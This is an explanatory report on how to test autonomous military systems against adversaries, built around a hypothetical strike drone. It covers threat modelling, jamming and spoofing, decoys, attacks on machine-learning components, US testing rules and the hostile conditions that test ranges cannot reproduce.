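# Testing autonomous systems against adversaries: what simulation leaves out and how to judge readiness

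## What adversarial testing is meant to show

Adversarial testing means testing a system against people or equipment whose job is to make it fail. Armed forces test missiles, radars and ships this way, and security teams do the same with computer networks. Such testing is especially important for autonomous systems because many of them will work without a human operator in places where an enemy wants them to fail. The enemy in the test is nearly always a stand-in, such as an old jammer, a target drone or a team of colleagues playing the other side. Most of the public evidence comes from the US military.

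An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions toward a goal without continuous human control. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and artificial intelligence as one way to carry it out. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, could find and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, long before today's machine learning.

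The Pentagon uses a narrower definition for weapons. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the same drone can fit either definition, depending on how its crew uses it.

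### One drone, four places to interfere

A small strike drone might carry a camera, a satellite navigation receiver, a radio, an onboard computer and a warhead. Its crew gives it a search area and a type of target, such as a self-propelled gun, and it then finds and attacks the target on its own. It has to sense, decide, communicate and act, and an opponent can interfere with each of these.

The drone works out its position from satellite signals and looks for the gun with its camera. Jamming, which drowns out a radio signal with noise, leaves the drone without a position. Spoofing, which replaces the signal with a false one, can be worse because the computer gets a wrong position and possibly nothing on board raises an alarm. Smoke and camouflage hide the gun from the camera, and a decoy makes a gun appear where there is none.

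Software then labels what the camera has picked up, chooses a target and plans a route. An opponent can disrupt this stage by changing how things look, so that the software mislabels them, or simply by reacting. Just Security describes a swarm sent after a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, and Just Security raises the question of whether the swarm has the authority to hunt them one by one. The case is also a testing problem, because an ordinary reaction by the tank crews has already put the software in a situation its users did not have in mind.

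The radio link is the weakest point of most present-day drones. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, most unmanned systems fall out of the sky or drift off course when the link is cut. More autonomous drones keep flying. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the targets, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the pilot's signal. However, operators cannot recall a drone while its link is down.

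Finally, defenders can physically disrupt the strike. Gunfire, nets or an interceptor drone can stop the aircraft on its final approach, and a metal mesh screen can set off the warhead too early to do much harm.

An error at one stage can also cause errors at the next. A false position gives the drone a sensible route to the wrong field. If a tractor there looks enough like a gun to the image software, the drone attacks a farmer even though every component has worked as designed. Testers who check the receiver, the image software and the flight controls separately can pass all three without finding this failure.

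The example is slightly more advanced than common practice. According to CSIS, automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine. CSIS says that nobody has fielded full autonomy on board a drone but, some pages later, that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. It is unclear whether the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target), is fully autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it reportedly can select and attack targets without an operator.

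### Why an opponent is not like bad weather

Engineers have long tested machines against heat, dust, rain and wear, which cause damage but are not directed at a machine's weaknesses. An opponent can choose the conditions the machine faces, so the risk of failure has to be calculated differently.

A system's overall failure rate is the sum of *p(c)* × *f(c)* over all conditions, where *p(c)* is how often a condition *c* occurs in use and *f(c)* is the chance that the system fails when it does. For weather, past records give a fair idea of *p(c)*. Opponents, however, choose the conditions as far as their means allow, and they will make those with the highest *f(c)* as common as they can.

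Suppose the drone always misidentifies its target under one odd combination of light and background, and that one flight in 1,000 meets that combination by chance. Testers who run 200 randomly chosen flights have about an 82% chance (0.999 to the power of 200) of never seeing the fault. Missing it matters little in peacetime, when it spoils only one flight in 1,000. But if an opponent discovers the fault and learns to recreate the combination on half of all flights, the same drone will fail on half of its missions.

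An opponent can exploit a weakness only if he finds it, can afford the means and is in the right place at the right time, and a weakness that is ruinously expensive to exploit may not matter. But a tester who samples conditions at random, as one would for reliability, is likely to miss the faults an enemy would look for. The alternative is to search for weak points deliberately, though people forget when they read the results that such a search does not give a failure rate. If ten clever attackers find ten failures, nobody knows how often a real enemy would manage the same.

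### Two kinds of test and four places to run them

In developmental testing, engineers find and fix faults while a system is still being designed. They often test one component at a time, and a failure gives them useful information. Operational testing comes later and evaluates whether typical users can do the job with the system under realistic conditions. Ordinary soldiers operate it, the enemy is supposed to fight back, and a failure counts against the system. In the United States, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges for Congress and the Pentagon whether combat testing was adequate.

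In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E wants to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests, so as to field weapons faster and catch faults while they are cheap to fix. There is a good argument for this when a system will face an enemy, since it is better to learn from a bench test than at the end of the programme that a navigation receiver cannot survive spoofing. The risk is that people will later treat data that engineers gathered under friendly conditions as evidence of how the system performs in combat.

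Both kinds of test can draw on four settings. An open range is land, sea or air space set aside and fitted with instruments, where the whole drone flies in real wind with a real crew. It is the closest thing to war that testers have, though safety rules, radio regulations and old range equipment prevent them from recreating many hostile conditions. A shielded chamber is a room whose walls keep radio energy in and absorb echoes. Testers can broadcast false navigation signals there at full strength without disrupting airliners or revealing anything to foreign listeners, but the drone sits on a stand with its camera pointing at a wall.

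In a hardware-in-the-loop laboratory, the real flight computer, perhaps with the real receiver, takes in simulated inputs and controls a simulated aircraft. The team can crash that aircraft a hundred times in a night, changing one thing each time. Pure simulation models the drone, the terrain and the enemy entirely in software. It allows many thousands of engagements at little cost, but all of them rely on the programmers' assumptions about the enemy.

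Every programme needs simulation because live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible", according to DOT&E. The office requires testers who use simulation to keep comparing its predictions with the results of physical tests. Pentagon rules also require someone to accredit each model for a specific intended use. A simulation that predicts fuel consumption well may be useless for predicting how a jammer crew behaves.

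### What goes missing with the operator

A person at the controls also detects faults. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission with a single first-person-view drone takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer for the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. If the map shows the drone over a river and the video shows a car park, one of them will probably notice. They can then navigate by landmarks, abort, or try again from another direction. Testing the crewed system counts all of this as part of the machine's performance.

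Without those people, only the software can notice that something is wrong. The Department of Defense's guidebook treats the absence of continuous human control as a key challenge in testing autonomous systems, and concludes that safety risks that used to rest with the user shift to the designer, the developer and the tester.

Learned components make this harder. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. An engineer can read a rule and work out what it will do with a strange input, but usually can't do this with a trained image classifier. The guidebook warns of "unknown performance in untested scenarios", and an enemy has good reason to create such scenarios. Human pilots are unpredictable too, but they tend to become cautious when things look odd, whereas a classifier may label a strange object wrongly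 and with high confidence.

### What the rules demand

The main US rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary watches how the system behaves and changes methods in response, so a test against a fixed script does not obviously meet the requirement. The military services must also design any AI in these weapons to withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing".

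The wording has changed since the first version in 2012, when the Department of Defense wanted its measures to "ensure" that weapons functioned against adaptive adversaries and did not mention countermeasures. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, reads the change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" as a softening. The new wording is also more accurate, since no finite set of tests can guarantee that a weapon will function against an enemy who has not yet decided what to do. The word "practicable" matters just as much to test planners, because it means they need not test against impossible countermeasures but must find out what the enemy can really do.

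Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. If the expected countermeasures later change so much that the weapon falls outside what those officials approved, the process starts again. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode designed for autonomous operation are exempt from this review, as are some defensive systems under human supervision. The testing requirement still applies to all of them. The strike drone is built to choose its own targets, so it would need the senior review even if its crew preferred to pick each target.

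The Department of Defense directive excludes unarmed vehicles and autonomous cyber capabilities. It therefore imposes no equivalent obligation for a reconnaissance drone or a program that defends a network, although the guidebook recommends the same principles for all autonomous systems.

A planner should check whether a new text has replaced the directive's 2023 wording. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders an update within 90 days, or by about 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July. By law, the defence committees of Congress must be told of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Senator Ruben Gallego, who worried about the haste, warned in a letter that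 weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that foreign adversaries might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. DefenseScoop reported the letter in *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Britain, along with the United States and dozens of other countries, has endorsed a looser standard, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its signatories agree that the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI should undergo appropriate and rigorous testing, within well-defined uses and over the whole life of the system. The declaration is broader than the US directive in one way, since it also covers unarmed systems. But the testing clause, as the Department of Defense summarises it, does not mention an adaptive adversary, so a government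 could test rigorously against accidents alone and claim to have complied.

Programmes may not follow such rules closely. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Those tenets come from a 2021 memo, which is less binding than a directive, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Six of the 10 had identified risks in operational use, which could indicate careful testing as easily as bad design.

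### Three claims that people confuse

Suppose the strike drone hits its target on 18 of 20 flights at a test range while a jammer is running, and the programme office reports that the drone "works under jamming". That statement could mean at least three different things.

One claim that adversarial testing can support is that the system worked in the test. For example, this drone, with this version of its software, hit its target 18 times out of 20 on those days, with that jammer at that distance. Anyone with the flight records can check this claim, and it will stay true whatever the enemy does.

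A stronger claim is that the drone works against the jamming units it will actually meet. To support that claim, someone has to show that the jammer on the range resembled the enemy's in the ways that matter to this receiver, and that its crew used it roughly as the enemy would. If the range's jammer was 20 years old, the 18 hits are still valid results against that jammer, but they may be very weak evidence of how the drone would perform in the war.

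The boldest claim is that the drone is ready for the mission. The mission might be to destroy guns along one stretch of front this winter, with tired crews, against jamming, decoys and interceptors all at once, and without hitting anyone else. The 20 flights covered a small part of that, so whoever judges readiness has to decide how much the untested part matters. They also have to know what the mission requires, which no test can show. If the drones are cheap and the army has thousands, five hits in 20 might be plenty. Even 18 hits may not be enough if the two misses landed on a village.

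## Writing down the threat and finding what is missing

Before anyone can judge how much of a mission a test covered, someone has to write down what the enemy might do on that mission. This document, which testers call a threat model, describes what the enemy wants, knows, has and can do against the system. It determines which jammers the range has to borrow and which scenes the simulation has to include. A threat missing from the model will usually be missing from the test too, and the test results won't show that it was left out.

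The US Department of Defense's manual for writing test plans, *DoDM 5000.100* (2024), requires planners to describe the threats they will test against and justify their choice. They must also assess the system against "the full spectrum of expected threats, including their combined effects". The parent rule, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), extends this to threats expected at any time in the system's life, including attacks that use AI.

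### From the mission to the opponent

The planner starts with the mission, because the same machine faces different enemies on different jobs. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of an aircraft that navigates by GPS and was meant for surveillance in a low-intensity conflict. If commanders later need it in a major war where GPS does not work, its original threat model will be wrong. A useful mission statement therefore names the place, the season, the enemy, the crew and what counts as success. For the strike drone, the planner would specify 30 kilometres of front, November to March and infantry crews, because "destroy guns this winter" is too vague.

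The next task is to list everything the drone depends on. Some of these things are on board, such as the camera, but many are not, including satellites, a radio link, a recent map, the images that engineers used to train the software, and the laptop that loads updates before a flight. A team can find most of them by going through a flight minute by minute and asking what has to be true for the next step to work.

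The Pentagon's manual uses a more formal method from safety engineering called system-theoretic process analysis. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each action and what feedback the controller receives. They then ask what would happen if a command came when it should not, came late, never came or stopped too soon. The drone's software gives the command to attack based on the drone's position and camera picture, so analysts ask how an enemy could trigger that command over the wrong field.

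For each dependency, the planner records five things about the opponent: his aim, what he knows about the drone, how close he can get to it or its data, what he can spend, and how freely he can change his methods. These details separate threats that look alike. A gun crew hanging up netting only wants to hide and needs to know almost nothing about the drone, while an electronic warfare unit that has captured a drone can experiment on it for weeks. The aim matters too, because an enemy who wants the drone to miss only has to confuse it, but one who wants to film it hitting a village has to steer it.

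Each threat then gets a range of values. If the threat model lists only "loss of satellite navigation for 60 seconds", engineers will build a drone that copes for 60 seconds, and testers won't find out what happens after 90. A better entry runs from what crews meet on an ordinary day to the most the enemy could plausibly manage, and the range should be wider when planners know less about the threat. Testing somewhat beyond that range helps find the point where the drone fails. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, similarly recommends stressing systems at least to the limits of their mission profile, and some systems beyond their normal operating limits.

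Finally, every entry gets a source and a date. Without them, a reader can't tell a measurement made last month from a guess in a five-year-old briefing. The date should be that of the observation, since an assessment published in June may describe what analysts saw the previous autumn.

### Where the entries come from

Intelligence assessments are the most formal source. US programmes use the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat Report, which covers the likely capabilities of the enemies a system will face. Such reports are often too general for a tester, who needs to know how long a jammer stays on, not just that the enemy has one. DOT&E's *Threat Representation* therefore directs planners to more detailed intelligence reports on individual enemy systems. This guidance is older, and the Pentagon has since cancelled the later edition of the guidebook it belongs to, but it is usefully detailed.

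Captured equipment can supply the missing measurements. Engineers can put a captured jammer on a bench and record its output, or take apart an interceptor drone to see how it finds its target. But a captured jammer is only one version and may be damaged, and engineers can learn little from it about how its crew used it.

Combat reports show how crews behave and are usually the most current source, but they are biased towards attacks that people can see. A pilot whose video turns to static will report jamming, but if a drone follows a false position into a forest, the log may record only that it was lost. Crews will therefore tend to underreport spoofing compared with jamming, especially when nobody is watching the drone's video.

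For learned components, planners can also use catalogues of attacks. A taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. MITRE ATLAS, a public database from the American non-profit MITRE, collects techniques that attackers have used or researchers have demonstrated against AI systems. Planners who think mainly about the battlefield can use these catalogues to remember earlier threats, such as an enemy tampering with the training images a year before the first flight. But an attack that works on image files in a laboratory may be impractical for a gun crew to carry out in bad weather.

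The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires survivability and lethality tests to include some of these attacks: data poisoning (tampering with the data behind the software), evasion (deceiving the software), interrogation (questioning it to learn how it works) and extraction. The glossary defines extraction so broadly that it could mean ordinary data analysis, whereas security researchers usually mean copying a model or recovering its training data. A planner should write down which of these meanings the test will cover. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI until procedures for testing them mature, but an enemy could attack both before then.

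*Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a Department of War (formerly Department of Defense) manual in force since 25 February, gives separate guidance on attacks through software and networks.

### Eight threats to one drone

The following table is a short threat model for the strike drone, with invented values and sources. The ranges describe effects on the drone rather than the enemy's equipment settings, because crews often know what happened to a drone long before anyone knows what caused it.

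| The drone depends on | What the opponent does | What he needs | Range to test | How he may adapt | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Jams the signal so that the drone gets lost | A jammer within range | No position for 30 seconds up to the whole flight | Moves the jammer or turns it on later | Crew reports, September 2026 |
| Satellite navigation | Spoofs the signal to steer the drone elsewhere | Knowledge of how the receiver reacts; a skilled crew | Position wrong by 50 metres to 5 kilometres, suddenly or gradually | Changes the size and timing of the error | Intelligence assessment, March 2024 |
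| Radio link | Cuts the link so that the crew cannot watch or recall the drone | Knowledge of the frequencies in use; a jammer near the front | Gaps of 5 seconds up to permanent loss | Follows the crew to new frequencies | Crew reports, September 2026 |
| A clear view of the gun | Hides the gun with smoke or netting | Cheap materials and some warning | 10% to 100% of the gun hidden | Changes the material or the hiding place | Drone video, August 2026 |
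| Image software | Sets out decoys to waste drones | Knowledge of what a gun looks like from above; wood and paint | One to ten decoys per gun, from crude to nearly perfect | Copies the decoys that drones attack | Captured decoy, July 2026 |
| Training images | Tampers with images so that the software learns wrong labels | Access to the developers' data or its source | 0.1% to 5% of the images altered | Waits for the next round of training | Attack catalogue, March 2025 |
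| A free final approach | Stops the drone with nets or an interceptor | Knowledge of the usual routes; nets or interceptors | One to four interceptors, with and without nets | Moves defences to the busiest routes | Crew reports, September 2026 |
| Navigation and image software at once | Spoofs the position and places a decoy where the drone will arrive | Everything for both attacks, and coordination between two units | Low, middle and high values of both, in every pairing | Changes whichever half stops working | Planner's inference, October 2026 |

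Nobody has reported the combined attack in the last row. The planner inferred it by asking what protects the drone from each attack alone. If the enemy only spoofs the position, the drone arrives over an empty field, finds no gun and can give up. If the enemy only sets out a decoy, the decoy is probably some distance from where the crew expects a gun, so the software has a reason to doubt it. With both attacks at once, the decoy appears to be where the crew expects a gun, which also makes the false position seem correct. A good way to find dangerous pairs is to ask what the drone falls back on when one dependency fails, and then attack the fallback as well.

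Testing against each threat separately can't replace testing against both together. Suppose the drone succeeds on 90% of flights under spoofing and on 90% of flights against decoys. Multiplying these rates to get 81% for both together is valid only if the causes of failure are independent, and here the enemy has deliberately linked them.

Testing every combination is impossible. If each of the seven single threats can be absent or present at a low, middle or high value, there are 4 to the power of 7, or 16,384, combinations. Weather, terrain, bystanders and friendly forces add more, and the Department of Defense guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations. Combining exactly two of the seven threats at those three values gives only 189 combinations (21 pairs times nine settings). A simulation can run all of them, and the planner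 can reserve real flights for the pairs in which one attack removes the fallback for the other.

### How threats drop off the list

The simplest reason for an omission is that an entry is out of date. In the table, the spoofing entry is two and a half years old, while most of the others date from the last few months. Sorting the entries by date makes the old ones obvious. If nobody does this, the first sign of a problem may be a drone that passes its tests and then does badly in its first week at the front. Recent entries can also mislead. According to the guidebook, adversary nations actively conceal their capabilities and mislead American observers, so a new report may contain what the enemy wanted people to see.

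Secrecy between offices is harder to spot. The guidebook mentions sensors and datalinks that operate at different levels of classification, each with its own "stove-piped" support. One office may know about the spoofing unit and another about the decoys, but if neither is allowed to read the other's files, nobody can write the last row of the table. Typical signs are threats with a name but no values, and a list without any combinations. It helps to have one person cleared to see everything, who passes on only the effect that testers must reproduce, such as a position error of two kilometres, which they can simulate without knowing how anyone learned of it.

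DOT&E wanted planners to identify the important threats first, then plan to obtain whatever the range lacks, and to state in the plan that any remaining gap is a limitation of the test. If the threat list exactly matches the range's equipment inventory, someone probably started from the inventory instead. For space systems, DOT&E set an order of preference. Testers should use the real enemy system if they can, then a realistic surrogate, then an accredited simulation, although validated models of enemy systems are scarce. The last resort is a "white card", on which an umpire tells the operators what has supposedly happened to their satellite. This gives the operators practice but doesn't show how the satellite would cope. The threat still stays on the list, so that people who read the results can see how weak the evidence is.

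In the same guidance, DOT&E says that testers are not justified in leaving out a threat just because the system was not designed to withstand it. An enemy may attack in ways the contract does not cover.

Planners leave out some threats because they assume a human will deal with them. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that many military systems rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, and that testers do not effectively check whether the person can. People may also overrule a machine that is right. In the paper's example, a system whose AI is 95% reliable is less reliable in practice than one whose AI is 90% reliable, because its users struggle to correct its mistakes.

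That comparison can reverse when an enemy cuts the link. Suppose drone A's software makes the right choice 95% of the time and its crew catches one error in ten, while drone B's software is right 90% of the time and its crew catches eight errors in ten. With a working link, and crews who never overrule a correct choice, A is right 95.5% of the time and B 98%. Without the link, they drop to 95% and 90%, so B does better in the trial but worse when the link is cut. A planner can find this mistake by checking, for every entry where the answer is "the operator aborts", whether the operator would still have a picture and a working control.

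Finally, planners tend to assume that the enemy thinks as they do. People who spend their careers on radio signals expect clever attacks on radio signals. Planners sometimes expect no attack at all. DOT&E criticised the "widespread assumption" that American space systems would operate in a non-hostile environment, which had limited what testers used against satellites. If every attack on a list requires a specialist and expensive equipment, the planners have probably made this mistake, since real opponents also use whatever is available.

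### A cardboard box and a traffic cone

The best-known military example comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its Squad X programme was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad in a complex urban environment. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it so that engineers could collect training data. On the seventh, Phil Root of DARPA turned the exercise into a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot without being detected.

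All eight Marines got past the system. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of himself, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. The system had learned what a walking person looked like, so it did not recognise people who moved differently or hid their shape.

The story comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, which quotes Root, so it rests mainly on the memory of one well-placed official. It is useful as evidence about how to look for threats, but not about how well current systems detect people, and Scharre warned in 2023 that the technology had already moved on. Six days of collecting data from cooperative Marines had not revealed the weakness. The Marines exposed it in a single day when they were offered a prize for beating the machine and allowed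 to behave oddly, which did not require any knowledge of its software.

In July 2023, an anonymous activist group called Safe Street Rebel did something similar to Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco. The group objected to the city being used as a testing ground, and found that a traffic cone on the bonnet would stop a car. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, the car flashed its orange lights and stayed still until someone removed the cone. The group had done this dozens of times within a few months.

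Several outlets confirm that the trick works, but the cause is less certain. Mission Local (2023), whose reporter accompanied the activists one night, wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency. A Waymo spokesperson told the outlet that this was a misunderstanding of how the vehicles operate. Neither company answered KQED's question about why the trick worked, so it is unclear whether their engineers had overlooked it or had accepted it as a consequence of cautious driving. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist, studied open-source driving software rather than these companies' cars. Wan told KQED that developers make such software very conservative because a safety violation would be so serious, and that ordinary objects can then make it behave strangely.

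The activists did little damage. They stopped about 10 cars on their best night, and in their experience company staff could arrive within 10 minutes. KQED reports that Waymo had roughly 100 cars and Cruise had 300 at night, so the activists stopped about 2.5% of the total. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Cruise also thought the cones had little impact on its fleet.

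The same weakness would be much worse in an autonomous supply convoy. Stopping is normally safe for a confused robotaxi, but an ambusher wants the lead truck to stop. Planners should therefore include the machine's safety responses in the list of dependencies and ask who would benefit from triggering them.

### Checking the list

A first, mechanical check is whether every dependency has at least one threat listed, or a written reason why there is none. In the drone example, this would reveal that nobody has considered the laptop that loads the updates. Checking the image software against the NIST taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS similarly reveals overlooked attacks on learned components.

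Another check works backwards from a disaster. The planner takes an outcome that must not happen, such as the drone attacking a farmer on a tractor, and lists every way an enemy could cause it. If the threat model leaves out one of these ways, either it is impossible or the model has a gap. This check often finds combinations of failures, because a disaster usually takes more than one.

People from outside the programme will find threats that the engineers missed. They should get the mission, a photograph of the drone, a small budget and a reward for stopping it, but not the existing list, which would steer them towards what the engineers have already thought of. Two groups working separately are better than one. If the second group's ideas are mostly new, the list is far from complete. It is encouraging if most of them are already on the list, though two groups of officers who took the same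 courses may have missed the same threats.

Planners can also test the process that produced the list by counting how many of the enemy tactics reported since last year were already on last year's version. If it contained three out of ten, they have little reason to trust this year's version much more, unless they have changed how they work. This check is easy, but it can only count tactics that somebody noticed. If an unnoticed tactic brought down drones that the log recorded only as lost, the check will miss it.

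None of these checks can reveal a capability that the enemy has kept hidden, and estimating the chance of such a threat is a separate problem. The checks also don't show which entries matter. Adding twenty unlikely attacks makes a list look more thorough but uses up flights needed to test the likely ones. It makes sense to keep one row for "something we have not thought of" and to reserve a few days of testing for it.

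## Which hostile conditions a test range cannot reproduce

A test range can stage only part of a threat model. Some attacks need special permission because they would disrupt civilian life. Others would endanger the people taking part or need equipment that nobody has built. Recording the reason for each gap is useful because a waiver may solve a legal problem in weeks, while a target missile that can't turn sharply enough needs new engineering.

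The fullest public account of these gaps is *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter in the annual reports of DOT&E, the US operational test office. The edition for fiscal 2025 (the year to September 2025) mostly lists investments that DOT&E wants. The previous year's edition explains more of the causes, though some of its details may be out of date. Both are partly requests for money, so they dwell on shortages. They also cover warships and fighter aircraft more than small drones.

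### Navigation and control signals

Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter can drown them out over a wide area. An enemy can exploit this, but it complicates testing because the jamming signal also travels beyond the range. Over flat ground, an airliner cruising at 10 kilometres is in line of sight of transmitters roughly 400 kilometres away. Whether a jammer affects it depends on the jammer's power and direction, but even a remote range has to consider air traffic overhead. Spoofing could also give a nearby pilot a false position.

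In fiscal 2024, DOT&E reported that US testers could not jam and spoof GPS frequently and at several ranges at once, sometimes because of Federal Aviation Administration rules. No US range had enough transmitters, or enough different kinds, to imitate the GPS, radar and data-link jammers of an equally advanced enemy. A year later, DOT&E was still asking for more transmitters.

Testers can jam briefly at a remote site, or feed false signals to a receiver in a shielded chamber. A brief test can miss errors that build up over time. Suppose the strike drone's position estimate drifts by one metre for every second without satellite signals. After a minute of jamming, the estimate is 60 metres off and the drone's camera may still have the right gun in view. After 20 minutes, the estimate is 1.2 kilometres off and the camera is pointed at another field. With cheap sensors, the error usually grows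 faster than that.

Control links share the radio spectrum with phones and civilian radios, so jamming them also needs permission. A tester can instead switch the link off on command, but real jamming seldom cuts it off completely and all at once. The video freezes and comes back, some commands arrive late, and the software has to decide whether it has lost contact with its crew or should wait another few seconds. A drone that handles a complete cutoff perfectly may behave badly when the link drops in and out.

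### Who must approve jamming

According to the defence technology outlet C4ISRNET in 2025, tests in the United States that interfere with GPS or communications need approval from the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates civilian radio. They must also follow the Pentagon's rules on the use of radio frequencies. Outside a military base, organisers need an FAA waiver to fly a drone beyond its operator's sight. Some requirements are looser on bases, where the airspace is already restricted.

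The approvals exist because signals that disrupt drones can also disrupt civilian aircraft, radios and mobile phones. Even at a range with the right equipment, a programme manager has to limit the effect on nearby towns and commercial flights. Many ranges lack the equipment, and the most advanced ones, such as White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, are in high demand from the military's most complex programmes.

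Domestic restrictions on jamming make testing hardest for small firms with little money and tight schedules. Cheap drones are among the weapons most likely to face heavy jamming in a war, yet their makers are the least able to arrange a test against it. The restrictions are also part of the reason some counter-drone training for soldiers leaves out jamming, according to a CBS report cited in Straight Arrow News' *Army wants drone testing to look more like Ukraine's battlefield*.

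Jamming trials may not be much easier to run in other countries. When the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology, looked for a foreign site for one, it found flight and radio restrictions similar to those in the United States. C4ISRNET does not name the countries, so this is weak evidence about Europe.

### Dense and agile signals

Many radios, radars, jammers and phones transmit at once on a modern battlefield. Some are agile, meaning their software can change the frequency or shape of the signal from one moment to the next. A test range with a few old transmitters cannot reproduce this crowding or these changes in signal.

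An enemy radar is especially hard to imitate because much of what matters happens after the signal returns. DOT&E found in fiscal 2024 that most radar emulators on US ranges and in laboratories reproduced only the transmissions, not the processing behind them or the logic that resists jamming. A real radar that loses an aircraft can change frequency and search again, but these emulators keep transmitting, so testers can't tell whether their jamming would have hidden the aircraft.

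Engineers need to know how an enemy's equipment works before they can reproduce it on a test range, so money alone will not solve the problem. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. According to DOT&E, the most capable adversaries also develop weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated, detailed models of them. Secrecy can also rule out open-air tests, which is one reason the US Navy and Air Force are moving some of this testing into a shared simulator.

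A 2021 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, quoted by C4ISRNET, found that most tests used old threat systems and lacked agile, software-defined ones. DOT&E's latest request for equipment that testers can rapidly reprogram suggests the finding still largely holds.

### Swarms, beams and missiles

A large drone swarm is expensive to buy and difficult to test. With 100 drones in the air, 4,950 pairs could collide. Each drone may also need a share of the radio spectrum and a tracking device so that testers can reconstruct what happened. DOT&E wants ranges to have safe areas with radio frequencies and instruments set aside for groups of unmanned systems, along with stand-ins that are kept up to date.

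Testers can fly a few real drones and add simulated ones to the defenders' displays. This lets a crew practice choosing among many targets. But simulated drones don't appear on real cameras or take up space on real radio channels, so the method is less useful for testing an autonomous system that relies on cameras and radio.

Directed-energy weapons damage a target with a beam of laser light or microwaves. A laser beam that misses its target keeps going, and its reflections can injure people's eyes. US ranges lack the safety equipment to fire powerful lasers in realistic open-air scenarios, and in fiscal 2024 the Army's laser facility at White Sands could test only one system at a time.

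To test an aircraft against an enemy's beam weapon, a range first needs a similar weapon. In fiscal 2024, US ranges had no stand-ins that could match the lasers and microwave weapons of an equally advanced enemy. Testers can expose parts of a drone to a beam in a chamber, but they will not learn from this whether an enemy could hold the beam on a moving aircraft through haze, or how the drone would fly with a partly blinded camera.

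Missile targets are also simpler than real missiles. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2024 that the US Navy's supersonic target, the GQM-163, could not fly the evasive manoeuvres or steep dives of some anti-ship missiles, and that its range was too short for some tests. The Navy has since been looking at ways to improve it. DOT&E also wants a target that cruises below the speed of sound and then accelerates past it, as some missiles do. The US Missile Defense Agency has made some progress with even faster targets, flying a hypersonic one in a flight mission for the first time in fiscal 2025.

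Decoys have had less attention but matter more for the strike drone. In torpedo tests, the US Navy uses American countermeasures that work differently from foreign ones. On land, DOT&E wants enough movable mock vehicles with the right radar reflections, camouflage and decoys. A mock-up takes serious engineering to deceive a fighter's radar, but much less to deceive a drone that relies on an ordinary camera. The drone's testers could build a wooden gun and cover it with real netting, so this may be one of the cheapest gaps to close.

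### Networks, satellites and live fire

A realistic attack on a live military network might interrupt real operations. DOT&E has suggested testing digital copies of some cyber forces' systems while the originals stay in use. Each copy needs believable traffic from both ordinary users and attackers, and skilled people to attack it. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E judged that the Pentagon's cyber test teams lacked expertise in several areas, including cloud systems, the protocols inside aircraft and weapons, and AI. A year later it again asked for more trained attackers.

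DOT&E points out that testers can't assess the whole system unless someone carries out the mission while the cyberattack is having its effect. For example, a red team could expose a weakness by getting into the laptop that loads the strike drone's updates, but testers still wouldn't know whether the crew would notice that the target list had changed.

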